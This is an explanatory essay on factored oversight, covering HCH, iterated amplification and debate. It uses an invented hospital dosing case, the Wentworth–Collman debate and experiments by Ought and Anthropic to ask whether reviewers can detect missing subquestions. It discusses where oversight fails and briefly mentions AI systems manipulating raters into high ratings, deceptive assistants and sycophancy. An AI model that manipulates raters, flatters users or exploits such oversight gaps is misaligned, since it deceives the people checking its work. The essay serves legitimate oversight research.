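# Whether a reviewer can check that an AI oversight system asks the right questions

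## How oversight by subquestions works

Factored oversight is a way of judging an AI system's work by splitting the judgement into subquestions. People or weaker AI models answer the subquestions separately, and a rule, a person or another model then combines the answers into a verdict. AI safety researchers have discussed versions of the idea since about 2016, mostly as a way to train or check systems whose output no single person can assess.

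Oversight by subquestions splits up work that is too long or too hard to judge whole. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such work "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough of them to judge how well an AI did them. Waiting for the results would work in principle, but the growth figures that show whether an economic policy succeeded take years to arrive. A system trained hard on a quicker measure, such as user satisfaction, may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

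Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that human overseers face longer and more complex outputs with every new model generation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, want AI agents to learn research tasks that people judge unreliably. One of the two leading approaches they see is to improve the training signal, for example by breaking the task into parts that people can supervise.

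*Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that studied divided reasoning, uses a thought experiment to illustrate how splitting up a question might help. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer questions, and during that time you can hand out 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. You could clearly do more than you could alone. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer has 10,000 helpers.

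### A hospital and its five questions

Take an invented case. A hospital is thinking of adopting an AI program that calculates drug doses. The supplier's file holds trial data, software documents and contracts, far more than one doctor could read, so the hospital puts the question "Should we adopt this program?" to an overseer. The overseer is the process that asks the subquestions and judges the AI's work, and it may consist of people, models or both. It asks:

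- How accurate was the program in its clinical trial?
- How much training will the staff need?
- Does the program keep patient records private?
- What will it cost?
- How often is it out of service?

The overseer recommends adoption if all five answers are satisfactory. The five questions and this rule for combining their answers form the decomposition. All five answers are satisfactory, so the overseer recommends adoption without having asked how the program doses children.

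The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to trust the overseer, here the hospital's medical director. She needs to know the overseer's coverage, which is how fully its subquestions include everything that could change the verdict. A missing question is one that the overseer did not ask and whose answer would have changed its verdict. A question about the colour of the program's menus would not count, because its answer would not affect the verdict. The question about children is missing from the list of five if the program gets children's doses wrong and the hospital treats children, but not if the hospital treats only adults.

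Christiano and colleagues work through a similar case, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. Their top-level subquestions compare the designs' usefulness, compare their costs, and search for risks that deserve closer study. They then split each of these further. One subquestion under usefulness is to identify routes or groups of users that a design may serve badly. A similar subquestion in the hospital's list might well have identified the children. Christiano and colleagues require only that the answers help at all, because training can make progress as long as assisted judgement is better than unassisted judgement. A medical director about to sign off a dosing program needs much more than an improvement on a snap judgement.

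### HCH, iterated amplification and debate

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised form of the scheme. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he, too, had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and the consultations form a tree. The tree is useful only if the questions get easier further down, because if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever works on it. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, described one way to make the questions easier. When Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, he names three lemmas that would settle it and gives each to a copy, who either proves the lemma or splits it again. Christiano guessed that ten levels, with ten questions and one day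 of thinking per person, would take someone who knows no calculus roughly as far as general relativity, and he added that most people are less optimistic. Nobody can build such a tree, which contains more than a billion copies of Hugh, so HCH serves as a definition of the target, which is what a person would conclude with vastly more time and help.

Iterated amplification is a training scheme that approximates HCH with a model in place of the copies. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human H receives a question and asks a subquestion, which the current model X answers. After several such exchanges, H writes a final answer. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. This imitator then answers many more questions with the help of copies of X, and X learns to predict the resulting answers. At first X replies at random, so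 H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering a question with access to a model M, and describes the training as repeatedly making M imitate Amp(M). The subquestions are used only in training. The finished model answers directly, and Christiano and colleagues point out that it may solve the task quite differently from the way the human split it. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in the human's place, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

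In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model, and each system is rewarded for winning. Under the rules in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. HCH would instead spread the question over many copies. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in an interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that one copy would look up flight prices, another the climates and another the travel rules. A debate follows only one line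 through this tree of considerations, and the debaters choose the line. Barnes added that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played well and brought up all the relevant criticisms.

In practice, a language model can do every step. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had models write subquestions, answer each one in a separate context and recombine the answers. Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a programming tutorial, sends all the subquestions at the same time, which is fast but means that no answer can inform the next question. If the hospital's overseer had asked in sequence, a reply that the trial enrolled only adults might have prompted a question about children. But asking in sequence carries a risk when the system under review supplies the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation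 as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer at deployment is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and that the model's replies can influence which questions come next.

Shi and colleagues tested an arrangement in which the model divides the task into subtasks, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to a human rater. The raters judged 3,957 items, including conversations that might contain deception and plans that might be unsafe. Majority-style votes of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. But on the items that Google's Gemini model got wrong by itself, where oversight matters most, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison is observational, and it does not distinguish between two possible causes: raters accepting wrong pre-filled answers, and subtasks leaving out the decisive point.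 On one of the eight datasets, a test of cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reading answers to questions they had not chosen.

### Wrong answers, wrong combinations and missing questions

Suppose the hospital adopts the dosing program and regrets it. The overseer may have answered a subquestion wrongly. For example, it may have reported that the program is out of service for a few minutes a month when the supplier's log shows several hours. The medical director could have found this error by comparing the answer with the log.

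The overseer may also combine correct answers wrongly. Suppose the hospital's dosing program is down for an hour a week, and the training course no longer has staff practise working out doses by hand. Either would be acceptable alone, but together they mean that nobody on the ward can reliably calculate a dose during that hour. If the overseer only checks whether each answer is acceptable on its own, it will miss this problem, even though both facts are in its notes.

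With a missing question, all five answers are right, the rule handles them sensibly, and the program still gives children the wrong dose.

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into modules that closely match these failures. An Answerer answers questions, a Checker builds the final answer from the subanswers, and a Questioner produces the subquestions, so a missing question is the Questioner's failure. Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction when they describe how AI agents could produce a misleading safety assessment. Individual research results can be wrong, or the results can be right but the assessment can still be wrong because it ignores how their uncertainties are related. In a footnote, they name another task that people supervise badly, which is steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough.

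Models have also left out necessary questions in experiments. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test of the delegation method that Shi and colleagues later adapted. Some items asked whether an AI assistant in a conversation was being deceptive. The model split these items into subtasks about the conversation's topic, and none of the subtasks covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Delegation gave the wrong answer on every deception item in all three datasets. The researchers diagnosed the problem by reading the subtasks afterward, and they could see what was missing because they knew what the items were testing. They propose classifying each item first and choosing a decomposition prompt to suit it.

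The same paper includes a case that could be called either a missing question or a combining step with too much to do. For logic puzzles, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic with full confidence, but it created no subtask for solving the resulting constraints. That work was left to the final combining step, which had no human input. The hospital's omission is more clearly a missing question, because none of the five answers concerns children.

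### The chance of missing a serious fault

A little arithmetic shows how much a missing question can cost. Suppose the work contains a serious fault. Let u be the chance that no question covers the fault, and let e be the chance that, where a question does cover it, the overseer answers that question wrongly. Then

chance of missing a serious fault = u + (1 − u)e

If u = 0.2 and e = 0.05, then of 100 serious faults in the kind of work this overseer judges, 20 fall outside all its questions, and it misses all of them. The other 80 fall under at least one question, but wrong answers hide 5% of them, which is four. The overseer misses 24 faults in total, so its chance of missing a serious fault is 0.24.

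Better answers help only in the four cases out of five where the overseer asks the right question. If it answered every question perfectly, e would be zero and the chance of a miss would still be 0.20. Halving e, from 0.05 to 0.025, lowers the total to 0.22, while halving u, from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers it to 0.145. With these numbers, most of the risk comes from u, so an overseer that worked only on its answers would reduce the risk only slightly.

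The formula assumes that the overseer combines its answers correctly. If it also had a one-in-twenty chance of combining them badly and so losing a fault it had correctly found, the total would rise to about 0.28. Where several questions cover the same fault, e is the chance that the overseer gets all of them wrong. u describes the overseer's record over many cases. Chance no longer applies to the hospital's finished list, because either one of the five questions covers children's doses or none does.

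The medical director can get a fair idea of e by picking some of the answers at random, having a specialist work them out again from the supplier's file, and counting the mistakes. This count covers only the questions the overseer asked, because an unasked question leaves no answer for the specialist to redo. She still needs a way to estimate u, if there is one.

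## The argument that watching the process cannot reveal a missing question

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want), argued that reading the overseer's questions to look for gaps would fail in the cases where the medical director needs it most. He published his research plan on 10 December 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, and developed the argument in the comments, mainly in reply to another researcher, Joe Collman.

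HCH was only a small part of the plan. Wentworth thought that simulating human researchers who work on alignment for a very long time might succeed, but he dismissed HCH as a bad approximation of this. He called it an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail as real ones do. He told Collman that bureaucracies fail even though most people in them mean well, because people rarely find a clean way to split a problem that nobody has split before, and they can't tell who has done good work in a field without knowing something about it themselves.

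Collman replied that this made HCH wasteful rather than wrong. Nobody expects HCH to be efficient, so it could spend more than 99% of its time making its answers robust. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that someone who can't distinguish a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't pick out a person who can, so extra helpers don't remove the difficulty. He also complained that defenders of HCH met every objection by saying that the people inside it could simply do whatever was needed. He thought these answers added up to a long unwritten list of things that people must remember to do, and that people don't reliably ask all the right questions as they go.

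### The argument step by step

Wentworth did not number his premises, but the argument has four steps:

1. To see that a particular question is missing, a reviewer must already know the question and know that it matters.
2. People want an overseer for cases in which the reviewer does not know which questions matter.
3. In those cases, the reviewer cannot see that a question is missing by watching the overseer work.
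4. The overseer's behaviour in those cases therefore gives its designers no feedback on how well it chooses questions, and they cannot use it to find the mistakes they failed to foresee.

Suppose the medical director has spent her career on adult wards and has never thought about how a program should calculate a child's dose. When she reads the five questions and their answers, the record looks equally good to her whether the program calculates children's doses well or badly, because none of the questions or answers is about children.

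"No feedback" has an exact meaning in probability. Reading the list tells her something only if a complete list and an incomplete one would tend to look different to her. Suppose one in five of this overseer's lists has a missing question, and let r be the chance that she notices the gap when there is one. Assume also that she never raises a false alarm. If she reads a list and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it still has a missing question is

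0.2(1 − r) / (0.2(1 − r) + 0.8)

If r is 0, the chance stays at 0.2 and she has learned nothing. The chance falls to 0.11 if r is 0.5, and to about 0.02 if r is 0.9.

In effect, Wentworth argues that r is zero whenever the overseer is worth having. Taken literally, that is too strong, since reviewers sometimes notice gaps in work they could not have done themselves. But r measures how well the reviewer spots the questions that this overseer misses, which may be much harder than spotting gaps in general. If she and the overseer have learned from similar cases, it will already have asked most of the questions she would notice were missing. She might be very good at correcting a trainee's list of questions and still have an r close to zero with this overseer.

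### Asking which questions to ask

An overseer could use HCH to choose the questions. The person at the top of HCH would start several separate HCH trees and ask each of them what to ask. Wentworth anticipated this proposal and asked why anyone should expect the resulting list of questions to be complete.

In the hospital's case, the overseer might ask ten copies of itself what a hospital should find out about a dosing program. They return forty questions, and none concerns children. The overseer could then ask how to work out what to ask. One copy might suggest starting with who will receive the doses, which would quickly lead to children, but it's also possible that none would. However many steps the overseer adds, at some point a person or model has to produce a list unaided, and the overseer cannot test whether that list is complete. Wentworth asked where the recursion stops and how whatever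 it stops at could produce a list with nothing crucial missing.

This regress rules out a guarantee that no question is missing, but the set of questions can still be improved. Forty questions probably cover more than five, and "Who will receive the doses?" is a good question however the overseer came by it. Copies of one person add little variety, though, because a question that never occurs to Hugh is unlikely to occur to a copy of him.

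In a later discussion, Wentworth described another way a large tree could go wrong even if everyone in it meant well. Each person must choose which messages from below to pass upward, and people may keep passing on a claim that something is urgent whether or not it is correct. In a very large tree, the claims that reach the top will be the ones people found hardest to ignore. For example, a dramatic question about hackers could reach the top instead of a dull one about children's doses.

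### Collman's replies

Collman would have the person at the top of HCH pass a hard question unaltered to something like a scientific community, because one bad division at the top would affect everything below. Many teams would try different approaches, others would condense and criticise their work, and others would judge which approaches looked promising. Helpers could also use "pointers", references that let them go back to whoever asked a question and find out what that person meant. In the hospital, a pharmacist, a software tester and a nurse from the children's ward would each get the whole question of whether to adopt the program, and the nurse would very likely bring up children.

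Wentworth replied that the error can occur before anyone divides the problem. An English description of a problem stands in for what people want and may not match it. Software teams regularly build the wrong thing even after their boss has explained the whole problem. This is a fair concern about the top-level question, and pointers would help only if a helper realised there was something to ask about. But it does not show that many teams with different backgrounds would all overlook what a single team overlooks, so Collman's scientific community remains a real improvement over one person with a list.

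Collman also objected to Wentworth's picture of the people involved. Collman had in mind a hand-picked team with carefully chosen tools and plenty of data, while Wentworth seemed to be thinking of ordinary office workers. Collman accepted that such a team would have to do a long list of things that nobody had written down. He wanted people in the system for that reason, since anyone who could write down all the requirements in advance would probably not need the people.

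Every problem that critics had raised so far seemed to have an answer, so Collman was "pretty confident" that his team would find that answer or a better one, given a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH. He agreed that stronger assurance would be desirable, but he doubted that anyone could get it without fooling themselves. Even with a complete list of requirements, they would only be guessing that the team met it. He was less confident about iterated amplification, because a trained approximation of HCH lacks the resources to set up a whole scientific community before turning to the question.

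The track record Collman relied on consists of problems that somebody had already pointed out. As Wentworth replied, a team that can solve a problem once a critic has named it may still fail to notice one that nobody has named. Collman's view that fair confidence is the most anyone can have is harder to dismiss. The medical director already accepts it whenever she trusts a surgeon, but she has years of outcomes to judge surgeons by.

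Wentworth pointed out that the argument also applies to our own reasoning, since people who overlook something cannot find it by watching themselves think. He said we can't do better in that case, because we have nothing beyond our own reasoning to catch its mistakes. He therefore preferred simulating researchers who work much as they do now. An accurate simulation would do at least as well as the researchers would have done anyway. Changing how they work might make omissions more likely, and in general nobody could find that out by watching.

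His argument therefore gives the medical director no reason to think she would do better without the overseer, since she would also forget the children if she decided alone. The argument removes one kind of evidence that the overseer's list is complete, but it doesn't show whether the overseer forgets more or less than she does.

### A good decomposition has to be found

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a related distinction in his newsletter summary of a series of posts on the theory of factored oversight. The series defines an explanation of a statement s as a list of other statements, s₁ to sₙ, together with the claim that they jointly imply s. Explaining each of these statements in the same way produces a tree, and a person must be able to check the statements at the bottom directly.

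An idealised debate only requires such a tree to exist for the correct answer to every question, because the theory assumes that the debaters play optimally and will find it. Shah explained that HCH needs more, because the people in it have to find the tree themselves. If an oracle told each of them how to split their question, HCH would be about as good as the idealised debate. The hospital's case has a good decomposition, consisting of the five questions plus one about children, but its existence doesn't help an overseer that asks only the five.

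The definition also helps locate the error that a missing question causes. Let s be "The hospital should adopt this program", and let s₁ to s₅ be the overseer's five satisfactory answers. The explanation also needs the claim that the hospital should adopt any program with these answers. If the program gets children's doses wrong, that claim is false, even though s₁ to s₅ are all true. The medical director can check s₁ to s₅ against the supplier's file, but to check the claim that connects them to s, she has to know what else could matter.

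The series expresses doubt that HCH would find good decompositions, because people learn how to split up a subject while they study it, which would be hard for HCH to imitate. A commenter on the series compared factored oversight to attending a meeting, presenting a report and leaving. People recall much of what they know only when something prompts them, and by then the person who could have spoken up has left. A children's nurse might object as soon as she heard that the program assumes an adult body weight, but she won't hear it if the overseer only asks her how long staff training takes.

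Shah was less pessimistic, because HCH could be enormous. If each person consults two others, a tree with 99 levels below the first person has about 2¹⁰⁰ members, or roughly 10³⁰, and iterated amplification could in principle approximate it in 99 rounds of training. He thought that reasoning on that scale need not resemble any individual's, and that methods closer to brute force become more feasible.

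A literal brute-force search would still exhaust the tree quickly. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10³² possible eight-word strings, a hundred times the number of members in the tree. Shah did not propose searching this way, and a sensible search would skip nearly all of these strings. But even if a search found every useful question, somebody would have to recognise which ones mattered for this program.

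### Whether organisations are a fair comparison

In 2022, Wentworth returned to the subject in a post he called an uncharitable rant, adding that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He accepted that division works well for some problems, as in production lines and competitive markets. But he objected to relying on it as the main strategy for AI alignment, because researchers would have to keep splitting the problem into smaller and smaller subproblems. A single subproblem that people could not split without missing something crucial would spoil the result.

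The requirement quickly becomes hard to meet as the number of subproblems grows. If people have a 99% chance of splitting any given subproblem without a serious omission, and the chances are independent, they would avoid serious omissions across 30 subproblems about 74% of the time and across 300 about 5% of the time. These figures assume that nothing later in the process repairs an omission, though Collman's competing teams might repair some.

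Wentworth cited an experiment by Ought, in which people worked on a programming problem in relay, and everyday business as evidence that people divide problems badly. He expected a business owner who knows little about law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know her business, to write a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contract law. Missing questions could well be part of the reason, since the owner doesn't know which facts are legally important and the lawyer doesn't know which facts exist. But Wentworth based the business example on his own experience of companies, not on measurements.

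Wei Dai challenged the inference from companies to HCH. He pointed out that people in real organisations want different things and are expensive to employ, whereas HCH consists of copies that share the same values and work for free. The economic theories he had studied about why firms exist and where markets lose efficiency all depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in those models would disappear.

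Wentworth thought the information problem would remain. He had worked at startups of about twenty people where hardly anyone tried to claim undeserved credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another and acted in good faith, but they spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Eventually they agreed that each person could do as they liked if they paid the others a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, which replaced most of the negotiating.

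Dai answered that working out the details of other people's situations is no great obstacle when labour is unlimited and free. He was sceptical of HCH himself, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared aims and free labour would fail to overcome the problems of real organisations. Shah added that an organisation of copies could develop a very elaborate way of working once and use it everywhere, whereas a human organisation has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this difference, but thought that if so much depended on it, it should be more central to the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority.

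This dispute is about how often a large divided process would miss questions. Dai may well be right that a tree of cooperative copies would miss fewer than a government department does. That would lower the risk for the medical director, but it would not help her notice the questions the tree still missed.

### Ways to get a signal anyway

Wentworth wrote that observing the process gives no useful feedback "unless we already know the answers". This exception allows for tests. The medical director could give the overseer the file of a program that the hospital rejected years ago because it miscalculated children's doses, and see whether any of its questions revealed the problem. She would already know which question to look for, as the researchers did when they spotted the missing subtask in the deception tests.

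In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" experiments, which use the same exception. People without expertise in a subject try to match an expert's performance by working with a model that has absorbed a great deal of that expertise. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post said the essential feature is a correct answer that the researchers withhold during the work and then use to score it. Wentworth liked the experiment but thought its outcome was predictable, since owners and their lawyers had been running the same experiment for centuries.

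Recognising a relevant question can also be much easier than thinking of it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a solution. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while an ordinary user can soon tell whether it works. Similarly, the medical director might never think of children's doses herself, yet see why they matter as soon as a nurse mentioned them. This weakens the premise that she must already know a question to see that it is missing.

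Wentworth later put this issue at the centre of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who devised HCH. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks solutions to problems are generally easy to verify, which would make delegation viable in some deep and general sense. Wentworth doesn't think solutions are generally easy to verify. Many computer scientists have the intuition that checking is easier than solving, but they are often thinking of problems in NP, a class defined as problems whose solutions are easy to check.

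A Sudoku solver has the complete rules from the start, so once every row, column and box is right, there is nothing left to ask. No complete set of rules exists for dosing programs. Similarly, in Jason Wei's website example, users can see that pages load, but someone who doesn't program would probably not think to ask whether other engineers can understand the code or change it later.

One example is enough to show that a question is missing, and the medical director can judge that example herself. To confirm that no question is missing, she would have to survey everything that might matter. She can easily recognise a good question when she sees it, but the overseer's own record will not supply the missing one, so it has to come from someone else, such as a rival team or an opponent in a debate.

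She might also learn how often the overseer misses questions without finding out which ones. Wentworth's argument concerns what a reviewer can see in a single case, while this rate is measured across many. She could estimate it by planting faults or by comparing independent teams, though each method has its own assumptions.

Later events expose some omissions too. Suppose the overseer approves fifty programs over several years, and three of them harm patients in ways that none of its questions covered. The hospital now knows of three missing questions and can add them to future lists. There are at least three, because other faults may not have appeared yet or may have harmed patients without anyone blaming the program. The hospital also learns about these omissions only after patients have been harmed. It can limit the harm by trying a program in one ward first, but some decisions about powerful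 AI systems may not allow a small first attempt.

### From known answers to unknown ones

These possibilities make the argument weaker than Wentworth claimed, but they do not remove its main difficulty. A test with a known answer shows how the overseer performs on problems that somebody has already understood. Success on such tests may not carry over to the problems the medical director wants to rely on the overseer for, which nobody at the hospital has understood.

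There are good reasons to expect an overseer to ask about known faults more reliably than about faults nobody has described. Experts have usually written about the faults they know, so a model may ask about children's doses, for example, because it read about them during training. The overseer's designers also know the famous failures and will have made sure that it asks about them.

Suppose the overseer takes 200 tests based on known faults and fails to ask the decisive question in ten of them, a miss rate of 5%. Suppose also that 30% of the serious faults in new programs are of kinds that nobody has yet described, and that the overseer misses half of those. Its true miss rate on new programs is then

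0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185

This is nearly four times the rate in the tests. Running 2,000 tests instead of 200 would estimate the 5% more precisely, but the medical director would learn nothing from them about the 30% or the half.

The reviewer could make the tests more like the real task, for example by using faults that experts discovered only after the overseer's model had finished training, so that neither the model nor its designers could have prepared for them. If the overseer asked the right questions about those faults almost as often as about faults known before training, she would have some evidence that its success carries over to the real task. That evidence would still come only from faults that experts eventually found.

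## Ought's experiments with divided work

Wentworth's argument does not rule out tests with known answers. Researchers have run several in which people or models each worked on part of a task and someone could check the result. Participants had to choose the questions in some of these tests but only had to answer them in others.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The relay experiment that Wentworth cited ran from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then handed the code and a shared notes document to someone new. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. In one of the easier ones, the solver counts the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

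Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, which came to about 47 hours of work. They solved four problems, or 10%. Fifteen of the 40 had fewer than five attempts, and leaving those out raises the rate to 16% at most.

The organisers did not give the same problems to people working alone, so this success rate cannbe compared with one for single programmers. They expected a lone player to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent about 70 minutes per problem on average, and much less on some, so they may have failed on many problems for lack of time. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

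Ought's researchers had a clearer idea of why progress was lost. New players tried to get as far as they could in their own ten minutes, when the group would have gained more if they had made the next person's work easier. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, so it was hard to attribute failures to the division of work. Strangers also introduced bugs that later players had no time to find. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one problem, and one wrong line of code was still there at the end. One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document and spending his whole turn reading it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

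Players decided what to do next, so the relay involved choosing how to split a problem. But the relay was scored only on whether the final number was right, and a wrong number could come from a bad split, a bug or too little reading time. The bug that defeated 41 players was an error in a step that somebody had already thought of. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence for Wentworth's view that people leave out crucial questions.

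Ought tested the choice of questions more directly in seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. Software called Mosaic showed each participant one question from a tree, usually for 90 seconds, to answer or to break into subquestions for others. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Based on these sessions, Ought described dividing up thought as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

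To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. Oracles make answers better and faster, but they can only answer the questions they are asked. The Mosaic sessions tested people's choice of questions, but the groups completed too few trees to show how often they missed a necessary question.

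### Arguments about film reviews

Ought (2020) ran a more controlled experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which people judged single steps of an argument without seeing the rest. An Ought employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, true or false, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

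The judges had not read the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. This second group was judging the connecting claim, which is the step that a missing question weakens. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

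Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their accuracy was 65% when they saw the claim with quotations and 69% when they also saw subclaims, but the results don't show whether this difference is real. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. In the 69% result, judges accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought also chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices gave 59% or 55% for the same arguments.

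Ought studied the mistakes using a setting under which the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of the nine, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film's reviewer was glad its political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims linked the excitement to the politics. The second expert could see this but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

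Quotations also misled judges when they lost their context. For a claim that a film was about high-school activists, the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review, Ought describes such cases as

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim looks likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely from the full review. Reviews could be up to 5,000 characters long, and the relevant context was often too scattered to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

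Under the same setting, the judges rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the employees who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a reviewer spends two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative without calling it innovative.

Ought employees, rather than the judges, chose the parts. They did so after reading the whole review, under instructions to pick claims that suited an argument with two layers. The experiment therefore tested answers but not the choice of questions. The judges did have to notice when several satisfactory answers did not add up to the conclusion, a skill the medical director also needs. The eight overlooked gaps suggest that this is hard even when the whole step fits on one screen. They don't give a value for r, the chance of noticing a gap, because Ought analysed only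 the arguments that judges got wrong and did not count the gaps the judges noticed.

### Models that split questions

In early experiments with language models, researchers also chose how to divide the problems. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gave the language model GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), with ten worked examples that showed how to solve them from the inside out. On problems with two layers, the model got about 39% right with this method and 4% when it answered directly. The experiment tested whether GPT-3 could follow the steps shown in the examples.

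It did far worse on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems where the model had to work out which calculations to do. It scored 21% to 22%, with or without worked solutions to imitate, when guessing would have scored 20%. The model may have chosen the wrong steps, but EleutherAI also blamed errors in the dataset, and GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic.

The 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, let the model write its own subquestions. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared three ways of reaching an answer:

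- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step and then answers.
- **Decomposition in one context:** the model writes subquestions and answers them in a single text, with the original question in view throughout.
- **Decomposition in fresh contexts:** the model answers each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question.

For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model asked when each had formed.

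The researchers wanted to measure faithfulness, which is how well a model's stated reasoning reflects the reasoning that produced its answer. They first cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it gave the same answer after only a few steps, it probably wasn't relying on the later ones. They then put a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. Finally, they had the user suggest a wrong answer. The model's reasoning did not mention the suggestion, so any fall in accuracy showed that something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

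| Measure | Chain of thought | One context | Fresh contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Fresh contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on all three measures, but accuracy was about four points lower than with chain of thought. A single context gave mixed results, making the model more sensitive to added mistakes but also more easily swayed by the user.

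All three measures assess whether the model's answer depends on the steps it wrote down. The hospital's overseer would do very well on them, because changing any one of its five answers to "unsatisfactory" would reverse the verdict. Its reasoning is completely faithful, but none of its questions covers children's doses.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. Users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking a question, and a model that ignored those opinions would disagree with them half the time. With fresh contexts, the model disagreed in 14.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers thought the score was probably better only because the model had phrased its subquestions badly, so that they didn't reveal the user's views.

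The model chose its own subquestions in this study, guided by 14 examples that the researchers improved by hand. The accuracy figures therefore reflect both its subquestions and its answers. The researchers found the decompositions generally sensible, but they did not measure how many wrong answers came from a missing subquestion.

### Later tests of how well models choose questions

An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the answering the same and changing only who writes the questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *RubricBench* with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer one point at a time. Models had to decide which of two responses people had preferred, using either their own rubrics or ones written by human experts. Over 1,147 pairs of responses, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with the models' own rubrics. Specialised systems that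 wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models were good at checking requirements stated in the instructions but bad at supplying unstated ones. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies a need for rest breaks and accessible routes. The hospital's missing question is similar, because the file doesn't include the requirement that a dosing program work for children. Giving models more computation to write their rubrics brought little further improvement.

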